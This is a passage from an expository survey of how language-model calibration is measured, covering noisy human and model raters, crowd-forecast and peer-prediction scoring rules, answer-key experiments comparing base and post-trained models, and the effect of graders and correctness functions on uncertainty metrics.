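- For estimating the error rates, the raters' mistakes must also be independent of each other.
- Each item must have one true label, so that disagreement means somebody is mistaken. Where the vote share is the intended target, there is nothing to correct.

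For language models the first assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose a model gives a group of answers a confidence of 0.9, and 60% of them are right. If the raters find such answers convincing and pass half of the wrong ones, the pass rate is 0.77. A researcher who corrects this rate with the overall a of 0.3 gets (0.77 − 0.3) / 0.65 = 0.72. The model then seems overconfident by 0.18, when the true figure is 0.30. The same thing happens when a model judge's errors depend on the length of an answer and longer answers also carry higher confidence. Independence is also doubtful when the three raters are language models trained on similar text.

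### What happened when researchers recalibrated to raters

Hanada and Futami tried the correction on four tabular datasets: census incomes (ACSIncome), credit-card defaults (CreditDefault), mortgage data (HMDA) and medical-expenditure data (MEPS). They trained six kinds of predictor on the original labels. To simulate two to four raters, they flipped those labels at random, with error rates that differed by rater and class. They then recalibrated the predictors using only the simulated verdicts, by temperature scaling and by a fixed-bin method that replaces every probability in a bin with the bin's average label. "Naive" recalibration treated the average verdict as the truth. The table gives ECE × 100 against the original labels of separate test cases.

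| Data | Before | Temperature, naive | Temperature, corrected | Fixed bins, naive | Fixed bins, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 12.22 | 3.00 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 12.50 | 5.54 | 9.06 | 1.51 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 15.33 | 4.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 19.12 | 12.09 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

Naive temperature scaling made calibration worse on all four, as the formula predicts, and more than doubled the error on HMDA. A rater who errs 20% of the time in both directions turns a true probability of 0.95 into a pass rate of 0.77, so fitting to the verdicts pulls good predictions towards 0.5. The correction improved calibration in every case except corrected temperature scaling on MEPS, which left the predictors slightly worse than before, though still far better than naive scaling did.

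These raters were simulated, and they obeyed the method's assumptions by construction. The second test used real people. CIFAR-10N contains 50,000 small pictures, each with labels from three people as well as an original reference label. Hanada and Futami reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles and took their probabilities from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Nothing guaranteed that people's mistakes were independent or unrelated to the model's confidence. An earlier study of the same labels had found that the errors depended on what was in the picture. The fixed-bin results, again as ECE × 100, were these:

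| Recalibration | Against reference labels | Against average votes | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 2.83 | 2.44 |
| Fitted to votes | 4.35 | 0.45 | 4.70 |
| Fitted to corrected labels | 0.47 | 4.29 | 0.48 |

A researcher who had only the votes would see the error fall from 2.83 to 0.45 and conclude that the recalibration had worked, but the error against the reference labels doubled. The corrected fit had excellent calibration to the reference labels but looked poorly calibrated when scored against the votes. The noise-corrected ECE tracked the error against the reference labels in all three rows, although it was calculated without them. So in this test the method worked despite some violation of its assumptions.

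None of these experiments involved a language model's answers. The closest work on language models concerns accuracy. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to model judges. They subtract a from the judge's pass rate and divide by b − a to get the share of right answers. They estimate a and b from answers that people have checked, which avoids the independence assumption but requires human labels that one could instead use to check the answers directly.

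In the comparison, eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings could reduce the number of human labels needed, even assuming unlimited free judgements and an ideal mix of checked answers. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, yet correcting its errors would take four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered most questions correctly, so a judge that passed nearly every answer would also have had high accuracy. A judge's usefulness depends on the gap b − a, which can be small even when overall accuracy is high. A calibration study would need still more labels to check whether a and b stay the same across confidence levels.

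### A crowd forecast as the label

For forecasts of real events, a crowd forecast often stands in for the outcome. ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark for language models, does this for market questions that have not yet resolved. The label is then a probability m rather than a pass or a fail, and the natural score is (p − m)², the squared distance between m and the model's probability p.

This can work very well. Suppose the crowd forecast is calibrated and already reflects everything the forecaster knows. Among all questions on which the crowd says m and the forecaster says p, the event then happens with probability m, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is

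(p − m)² + m(1 − m)

The second term is the same for every forecaster who answers the question, so the closer a forecaster is to the crowd, the better their expected Brier score.

When there are few questions, the crowd's forecast can be a better label than the outcome. Suppose the crowd's 0.7 is the true probability, and one forecaster says 0.6 while another says 0.9. The 0.6 forecast is closer and has the better expected Brier score, 0.22 against 0.25. But whenever the event happens, the 0.9 forecast scores better. Scoring against a single outcome therefore favors the worse forecaster 70% of the time, while scoring against the crowd's forecast always favors the better one.

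Scoring forecasters by their distance from the crowd penalizes those who know something the crowd doesn't. Suppose the crowd gives a probability of 0.5 on every question in a series, but an insider knows that the true probability is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.1 for the rest, and reports those values. Scored against outcomes, the insider has an expected Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for someone who copies the crowd. Scored by squared distance from the crowd, the insider gets 0.16 and the copyist gets a perfect 0.

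The 0.16 equals the gap between 0.25 and 0.09 because, for a calibrated forecaster who knows everything the crowd knows and more, the mean squared distance from the crowd is exactly the amount by which the forecaster's Brier score beats the crowd's. A test with crowd labels therefore counts as a loss the same distance that would be a gain if the forecaster were scored against outcomes. Such a test can show a language model catching up with the crowd, but not overtaking it.

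*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) states the condition for honesty differently. It assumes that the forecaster knows the true probability θ of an event and that the scorer has only a proxy for it, such as an average of other people's forecasts. Squared distance from the proxy is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it averages θ across events with true probability θ, even if it is wrong on every one of them.

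Lack of bias is easy to confuse with calibration. The crowd that always says 0.5 is calibrated, because half of the events happen, but it is badly biased in the sense used here, because it says 0.5 even for events whose true probability is 0.9. A crowd forecast can be both calibrated and unbiased only if it always equals the true probability. A calibrated crowd that lacks information will stay too close to the middle, and a better-informed forecaster who wants a good proxy score should move towards the crowd's forecast.

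Averages also stay too close to 0.5 because each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private, and both see heads. Each should then forecast heads on the next flip with probability 0.68, so their average is also 0.68, but someone who had seen both flips would forecast 0.76. To correct for this, Witkowski and colleagues push the average forecast x away from 0.5 with the formula x² / (x² + (1 − x)²). This would turn 0.68 into 0.82, which is too high for the coin example, but the exponent of 2 had worked best on earlier seasons of the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament they studied.

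They tested the proxy on 98 of the tournament's geopolitical questions by measuring how often it identified the better of two forecasters. For each pair, they used each method to pick a winner on 30 questions, then compared that winner with the one outcomes picked on 30 other questions. The second winner might not be the better forecaster either, so they used how often two sets of outcomes agreed to estimate how often each method was right. With 30 questions, outcomes picked the better forecaster 82% of the time and the proxy 73% of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes, as expected from a label less affected by luck. But as questions were added, the proxy's success rate levelled off below that of outcomes, which suggests a remaining bias.

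### Rewarding agreement when no outcome will come

A crowd forecast is usually used only until the outcome is known. Some questions won't be resolved for decades, if ever, so the only labels available are other people's reports. Economists and computer scientists have designed several scoring rules for this case. They all reward some form of agreement, so each works only under conditions where agreement favours the truth.

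The oldest family of methods is called peer prediction. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, trace one of its founding methods to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. The organiser uses one rater's verdict to forecast a second rater's, then scores the forecast with a proper rule. For two of the raters from the earlier example, the second will pass an answer with probability 0.84 if the first passes it and 0.36 if the first fails it. The organiser enters the matching probability on the first rater's behalf and gives it a Brier score against the second rater's verdict. If the first rater is honest, that probability is what they actually believe, so honesty has the best expected score.

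This argument assumes that the second rater is honest. If everybody passes every answer without reading it, the organiser enters 0.84 each time, the peer always passes, and each rater's Brier score is 0.03, which is better than the 0.17 that two honest raters can expect. Nobody gains by being the first to start reading, so the arrangement is stable. Liu and Chen cite experiments in which people settled into dishonest arrangements more often than honest ones, though Witkowski and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether such arrangements are a problem in practice. Later versions of the method reward honesty at least as much as any other stable arrangement, but at least one other always earns the same reward. The original method also requires the organiser to know the 0.84 and the 0.36 beforehand.

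In the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method Prelec published in 2004, each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else's answers will divide. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, for example if 40% of people give it and the average prediction was 25%. People tend to treat their own view as evidence that others share it, so each respondent should expect the group to underestimate how common his or her honest answer is. Answering honestly can therefore raise a person's expected score even if that person expects to be in the minority. The proof assumes many respondents who share the same prior beliefs and expect each other to be honest. An answer can also be more common than predicted for reasons other than being true.

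Liu and Chen try to recover the score that each person would have received from the true outcomes. Their surrogate scoring rule applies the correction for a and b to the score instead of the label. If S₁ is the Brier score that a forecast would get if the event happened and S₀ the score if it didn't, the surrogate scores are

after a verdict of 1: ((1 − a)S₁ − (1 − b)S₀) / (b − a)

after a verdict of 0: (bS₀ − aS₁) / (b − a)

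The expected value of the corrected scores equals the score against the truth. If a rater passes wrong answers with probability a = 0.3 and right answers with probability b = 0.95, a forecast of 0.6 gets 0.145 after a pass and 0.452 after a fail. When the answer is right with probability 0.6, these average 0.240. A forecast of 0.69 averages 0.248, so the honest forecast of 0.6 again gets the better (lower) score.

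When a and b are unknown, they estimate both from how often two and three people agree, much as Hanada and Futami do. Reporting honestly is then each person's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as the others' reports carry some information about the truth. If everyone always gives the same answer, this shows up in the estimates and everyone scores zero. The result requires the usual assumptions of independent mistakes and constant error rates, plus many tasks and participants, and people who follow the same strategy on every task. The organiser must also know which of the two labels is more common overall.

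They tested this on seven sets of human judgements about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The estimated Brier scores were close to the true ones, with a mean squared error between 0.002 and 0.02. Scores from the truth serum were on a different scale, and they generally failed to rank the participants by their true performance. The estimated error rates were less reliable than the estimated Brier scores. On the general-knowledge questions, people's true error rates for the two classes were 49% and 45%, but the estimates were 35% and 31%. On skin lesions, the true rates were 29% and 43%, but the estimates were 13% and 29%. Shared misconceptions would make the estimates too low, because agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as agreement on a right one.

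*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler method, which divides forecasters with good track records into two teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The idea is that the best way to predict a careful forecaster's answer is to work out the answer carefully oneself.

Their example shows how this can go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could all say 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because anyone who deviates loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects it to lead to the same number, only 500 million is stable.

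The insider problem also arises here, because a forecaster who has read an untranslated article that the other team is unlikely to find has an incentive to leave it out of the forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This helps with facts that anyone might find, but not with an insight that only one forecaster is able to have.

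They also ran a randomised experiment with questions that would resolve soon enough to measure accuracy. The 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and a second for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in an earlier tournament. A third group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The median error, on a standardised scale where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast rather than its midpoint, the accuracy group had a small but statistically significant advantage over the panel group (−0.61 against −0.51).

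So people who try to match good forecasters do nearly as well as people who try to be right, at least when the panel is known to be good and both groups can look up the same data. The superforecasters had a median error of −0.87 on the first measure, so few participants could have known better than the panel, and the experiment could hardly show what harm the rule does when someone does know better. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity's survival in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. On those questions, no forecaster has a long-range track record to establish that a panel is good, and the rule would not penalize an error that the whole panel shares.

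## Experiments on questions with an answer key

When an answer key or a calculation determines which answers are correct, a wrong answer is marked wrong however persuasive it is. Many of the clearest results on language models' calibration come from tests scored this way. Most of these tests compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the assistant that developers make from it through further training, called post-training. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

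### Early results on multiple-choice questions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic base models ranging from 0.8 billion to 52 billion parameters. The questions came from every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large public collection, and from other sets such as MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt listed the options by letter, and the researchers used the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that option.

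The largest model was well calibrated, even on hard logic questions and on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But across the BIG Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration error were not visibly related, so a model could do badly on a task and still be well calibrated on it.

The result depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and the 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability. Twenty solved examples didn't help. With four concrete options, a model only has to compare them, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each remaining option is right, which is closer to what a user needs.

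Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but much less well calibrated on other tasks. On arithmetic, the predictor trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.93 and a Brier score of 0.19. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training raised the AUROC only to 0.99 but cut the Brier score to 0.04. The trivia-trained predictor could therefore already rank the arithmetic questions, and its error was mostly in the overall level of its probabilities. On a story-completion task, it gave low probabilities to everything and had a Brier score of 0.43, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

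A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed two calibration curves for the same subset of MMLU. The base model's curve lay close to the diagonal, while the post-trained model's lay well away from it. The two versions did equally well on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, so post-training worsened calibration without a general loss of ability.

The damage to calibration may be simple to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF looked very badly calibrated, but that temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected it on three different question sets. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.86 and 0.14. Since the same temperature worked for all three sets, RLHF seems to have made the model's probabilities too extreme in a fairly uniform way and left their order useful. They warned that more intensive training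 might damage calibration in ways that no temperature can correct.

Newer models can also be better calibrated than older ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When the models assigned an answer a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time.

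A user can also ask a post-trained model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested this with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and TruthfulQA. Stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. This suggested that asking was a simple way to avoid the effects of post-training on calibration, but later results have been less encouraging.

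### When base models are calibrated over meanings

Multiple choice is an easy case because the whole answer is a single token. Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether base models are also calibrated when they answer in their own words. They had the model answer each question repeatedly and measured its confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning.

Their theory starts from the training objective. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. Making that answer somewhat less likely on all such questions would improve the logarithmic score that training optimises. A well-trained base model should not leave such an easy gain unused. But the model writes one token at a time. To make every way of saying "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust its very first token, and for that it must already carry an estimate of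 how often it will end up at Paris. The theory therefore predicts calibration where a model can predict its own answer before writing it. (They prove in full that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such gains. The other steps have partial proofs and experimental support.)

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training on rewards, which no longer optimises a proper score. The same is true when a model uses chain of thought, because it writes out its reasoning first and so cannot predict its answer at the start.

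More than 650 evaluations tested this on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems, with up to 10,000 questions per set and 50 sampled answers to each question. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, a chain of thought. Nearly all the base models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and most of these were overconfident.

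The base model Mistral-7B and a version trained to imitate example answers, still using the logarithmic score, were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. This difference in training may also explain why fine-tuning sometimes doesn't harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures, before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened.

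Chain of thought made base models underconfident on mathematics. Suppose that 30 of a model's 50 attempts at a question reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but the confidence in it is only 0.6. If most questions look like this, accuracy is close to 1 and the model appears underconfident by about 0.4.

To test the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a small add-on for each of five base models to give the model's eventual answers directly from the question. The model was usually well calibrated where the add-on succeeded, but calibration was poor where it failed, as with chain of thought. Testing the add-on needs no answer key, because it has to match the model's answers, right or wrong.

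Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they found no improvement in calibration with more capable models. The results don't contradict each other, because Kadavath and colleagues measured letter probabilities and the other study measured agreement in meaning.

The theory also implies that a base model's confidence matches the truth only where the writers of similar texts mostly got the answer right, because the model learns to match the text people write. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA would be consistent with their theory, since many people repeat the misconceptions it covers. The good result on TruthfulQA in 2022 came from a format that showed the model the right answer among the options.

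### Answers presented as the model's own

People usually use post-trained models in a chat format, where hidden markers distinguish the user's text from the assistant's. Earlier comparisons had mixed the effects of this format with those of post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by also running post-trained models without the markers. The table gives ECE on MMLU, with the probabilities of the answer letters as the confidence.

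| Model (billions of parameters) | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training does most of the damage and the chat format adds a little. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same steps.

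These figures cover all four options of each question, as the GPT-4 curves did, while Kadavath and colleagues computed ECE from the top option alone. Including all four options can halve the ECE. Suppose a model gives its top option 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other three options. Its ECE is 0.20 for the top option alone. The other options each have a probability of about 0.03 and are right 10% of the time, a gap of about 0.07, so the ECE over all four is 0.10. Differences in ECE between papers may therefore come partly from this choice.

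The same issue helps explain why stated confidence did so badly here. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each post-trained model the four options of a question one at a time, as if it had given that answer, and asked for a percentage. ECE averaged 0.61 across the six models. Three in four of these answers are wrong, so a model that gives 90% every time has an ECE of 0.65. If it rated only its own choices and was right on 73% of them, giving 90% every time would produce an ECE of 0.17. The 0.61 therefore doesn't refute the good results for stated confidence in 2023, which came from other models and mostly other questions. But P(True), the probability of the word "true" when the model judges an answer, had an average ECE of 0.29 on the same options, so asking for a number was the worse method for these six models.

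The main experiment varied who appeared to have given the answer by placing it in either the assistant's turn or the user's message. It measured the models' confidence in the answer with P(True), a percentage, or a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, on average by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. ECE was also higher for these answers in all 18 combinations of model and method, significantly so in 15.

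Models were more confident in answers placed in the assistant's turn than in the user's, even though many models tend to agree with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in the assistant's turn as one it must have had reason to give. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences should sum to 100%. Depending on the method, they summed to between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's.

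The wording of the percentage prompts also differed slightly ("your answer" in one, "the answer" in the other), so the phrasing may account for part of the effect. But the effect also appeared outside multiple choice, on grade-school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. It isn't limited to small open models either, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it on MMLU, by 8 to 22 points depending on the method. As a remedy, the researchers propose pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. This reduces overconfidence without retraining, but sums above 135% show that much of it remains.

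### Probabilities that the prompt fixes

An answer key can show that a model is overconfident across many questions, but not how confident it should have been in any one answer. When a prompt describes coins, dice or coloured marbles, the correct probability can be calculated from the numbers in the prompt. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) used such prompts in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* to test whether models' token probabilities match the correct ones.

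For example, a model has to give the colour of a marble drawn blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability of red is 0.5025, but OpenAI's gpt-4o put 99.7% on red, according to Kensho's follow-up paper, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025). Comparing the model's answer with the known probability reveals the error after one prompt, whereas scoring it against a single draw would make it look almost perfect whenever the marble was red.

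Lovering and colleagues also varied details that should not matter, and found that the order of the options, the choice of words and how common the words were all affected the probabilities. The small model gpt-4o-mini often picked the first option and Llama-3.1-8B the second, regardless of the numbers in the problem. Kensho shows how these biases can combine. When a prompt listed purple before white, gpt-4o-mini gave purple nearly all the probability in all 100 problems, although white was more numerous in half of them. When white came first, the model picked the more numerous colour 99 times out of 100. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it never changes which option has the highest probability.

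The researchers summarised the errors by measuring how much probability would have to move to turn a model's output into the right distribution, so a perfect score is zero. Always choosing the larger number scored 0.47, and three of the six models in Kensho's comparison did worse. The best two, gpt-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.40. Assigning the probabilities at random scored 0.27, better than any of the models.

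When Kensho ran 10,000 new examples on each of the later models, they were not clearly better. The model gpt-4.1-mini almost always picked the first option. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, always picked the more numerous colour. That colour is the likelier answer, but always picking it gives the same result for 99 marbles against 98 as for 99 against 1.

There is some merit to the objection that an assistant asked to finish a sentence may reasonably give the more likely word, since nobody asked it for a probability. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a model, told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, repeated the figure correctly when asked but did not give the word "heads" a probability of 0.7. So the marble results are evidence about token probabilities, not about stated confidence. They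 matter most to people who read token probabilities as the chances of events, or who have a model simulate random choices.

### What an answer key misses

Some reference answers are wrong. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA was faulty. If 3% of the references in a key are wrong, and right answers to those questions are marked as errors, then using the key is equivalent to using a rater who accepts 97% of right answers and no wrong ones. Measured accuracy is then 0.97 times true accuracy. A calibrated model's answers at 0.5 appear right 48.5% of the time, which is a small difference. Its answers at 0.99 appear right 96% of the time, so their apparent error rate is about four times the true one. Faults in the key therefore matter most for the strongest models and the most confident answers.

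Other questions have too many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite whole number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, even if it doesn't know what "composite" means. If a model does know and names a different composite number each time, a measure based on agreement between its answers will give it very low confidence.

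Refusals also create a problem, because they come with no confidence to score. Suppose a researcher gives two models the same 100 questions. On 60 of them, each model gives a confidence of 0.8 and gets 48 right. On the other 40, the first model declines to answer, while the second gives a confidence of 0.5 and gets 10 right. If the researcher drops the refusals, the first model has an ECE of 0 and the second an ECE of 0.10. But the second model is more accurate over all 100 questions, with 58% right compared with 48% for the first.

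A benchmark can reward or punish refusals, depending on which number it reports. Most report only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, argue that "I don't know" then earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model optimised for these benchmarks should always guess. Researchers who measure calibration should say how many answers they left out and why. For instance, Nakkiran and colleagues dropped mathematics answers longer than about 15 characters when the prompt had asked for a short answer, because some models reasoned at length anyway.

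The most serious limitation is that few kinds of question have an answer key. Kapoor and colleagues tested Llama and Mistral models on the same MMLU questions with and without the answer options. With the options, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, and the separation was better in more accurate models. Without them, length-normalised token probabilities generally failed to predict correctness, and the results were not consistently better in more accurate models. Good calibration on multiple-choice exams is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in the free text that most users read.

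### Calibration in model reports

Developers have the data to publish calibration figures but seldom do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. For each model, they found results on dozens of tests but no calibration figure. Their review is an illustration, not a full survey, and they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Hu and colleagues say that no major release since GPT-4 has explicitly evaluated calibration.

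The extra work is unlikely to be why these reports leave out calibration. Most of their tests already produce right-or-wrong labels, so a developer would only have to record a confidence for each answer. OpenAI did this in its SimpleQA paper and found that every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. Some benchmarks now supply part of what is missing. Hu and colleagues name HELM, a broad suite of tests, and the leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, as steps towards reporting calibration alongside accuracy.

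Outsiders can run only some of these experiments. Kensho found that most of OpenAI's reasoning models do not expose their token probabilities, so nobody outside the company can plot calibration curves for those models like the ones for GPT-4.

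## Experiments on free-text answers marked by a grader

Scoring a model's confidence in free-text answers requires a correctness function, a rule for deciding whether an answer is right, because right answers rarely match the reference answer word for word. Two studies from 2025 found that the choice of function can determine which confidence measure looks best. The usual choice is a language model that judges the answers. Recent judges agree with people on at least nine short answers in ten, which makes them far better than counting shared words, but this agreement doesn't show that the people were right.

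### How a sentence becomes a label

The oldest correctness functions count words. Researchers used ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004, to score summaries before they applied it to question answering. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Recall is the length of this series divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the answer. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either one is low.

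Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". One word matches, so recall is 1, precision is 1/6 and F1 is 0.29. The researcher then needs a threshold to label the answer correct or incorrect. Published studies have used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and this correct answer passes at 0.1 but fails at 0.3. The one-word answer "Paris" passes at every threshold. If the reference is instead "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83.

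With recall alone, extra words in an answer no longer lower its score. But a reply that names Paris, Lyon and Marseille then gets a perfect score even if only one of them is correct.

Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning rather than wording. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. SentenceBERT makes one list for each whole text, while BERTScore matches every word with the most similar word in the other text. Both can recognise a paraphrase, but they still need a threshold for counting an answer as correct. A wrong answer can also be close in meaning to the right one, for example when both are French cities.

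A model can be used to judge whether the answer agrees with the reference. AlignScore, a fairly small model trained for this purpose, outputs a score. More often, researchers give a large general-purpose model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask for a yes or no, which, unlike a score, needs no threshold.

### The same answers under seven correctness functions

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven correctness functions of these three kinds. Four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answered questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, NQ-Open and SQuAD. NQ-Open contains real Google searches, and each SQuAD question comes with a passage that holds the answer. The researchers prompted the models to answer in a single brief but complete sentence.

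The team then applied eight measures of uncertainty. Some used the token probabilities of one answer, with or without a correction for length. Others compared several sampled answers. The rest were probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The team used AUROC to measure how well each one separated right answers from wrong ones.

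Changing only the correctness function changed both the AUROC values and the order of the eight methods. The researchers included answer length as a baseline, treating longer answers as less certain. This baseline was competitive when word overlap or embedding similarity supplied the labels, but came last when either model judge supplied them.

Four human annotators marked each of 450 answers, 150 from each question set except SQuAD, to show which labels could be trusted. The two model judges agreed best with the annotators, followed by a strict form of ROUGE-L that required every word of the reference. Most of the other functions agreed poorly. Some showed no agreement at all, because a badly chosen threshold gave nearly every answer the same label. No single threshold worked everywhere, since the best value depended on the question set and on how wordy the replies were.

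This check covered only one of the four models, because all 450 hand-marked answers came from Qwen2.5-7B. The prompted judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since AlignScore is not from that family and also agreed well with the annotators.

### Random errors and errors with a shared cause

Every grader makes some mistakes. Santilli and colleagues prove that if these mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, they pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of the methods stays the same. They also consider the case where some property of the answer affects both the grader's mistakes and the confidence score. These mistakes distort AUROC by different amounts for different methods, so the ranking can change.

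Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long. Method L gives every short answer a confidence of 0.5 and every long answer 0.2. Method M ignores length and gives high confidence to 70 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. The grader marks 30 of the right answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes.

| Labels | AUROC of L | AUROC of M |
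|---|---|---|
| No grading errors | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Grader fails 30 right answers at random | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Grader fails 30 long right answers | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The grader makes the same number of mistakes in the last two rows, and M gets the same score in both. L contains no information about correctness, but it moves into first place when the grader, like L, is biased against long answers.

L also starts to look calibrated. The biased grader passes 50 of the 100 short answers and 20 of the 100 long ones, exactly as L's confidences of 0.5 and 0.2 predict, so L has an ECE of 0 against the grader. In truth half of the long answers are right, and its ECE is 0.15. (Santilli and colleagues measured only ranking, so their experiments don't show how large this effect is in practice.)

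The researchers show that in real data, answer length affects both the uncertainty measures and the answers' scores. A product of token probabilities falls with every added token, and several other uncertainty measures also correlated with length, some positively and some negatively. F1 scores also fall with length, because precision falls. When the researchers plotted scores against length for the answers on which all four annotators agreed, ROUGE-L gave higher scores to shorter answers, but AlignScore did not.

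They expect other shared causes that are harder to spot. An unusual word in an answer can make the model less certain and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. When a model judge marks answers that include a stated confidence, vocabulary or writing style might affect both that confidence and the judge's mark.

### How much the scores fell under a model judge

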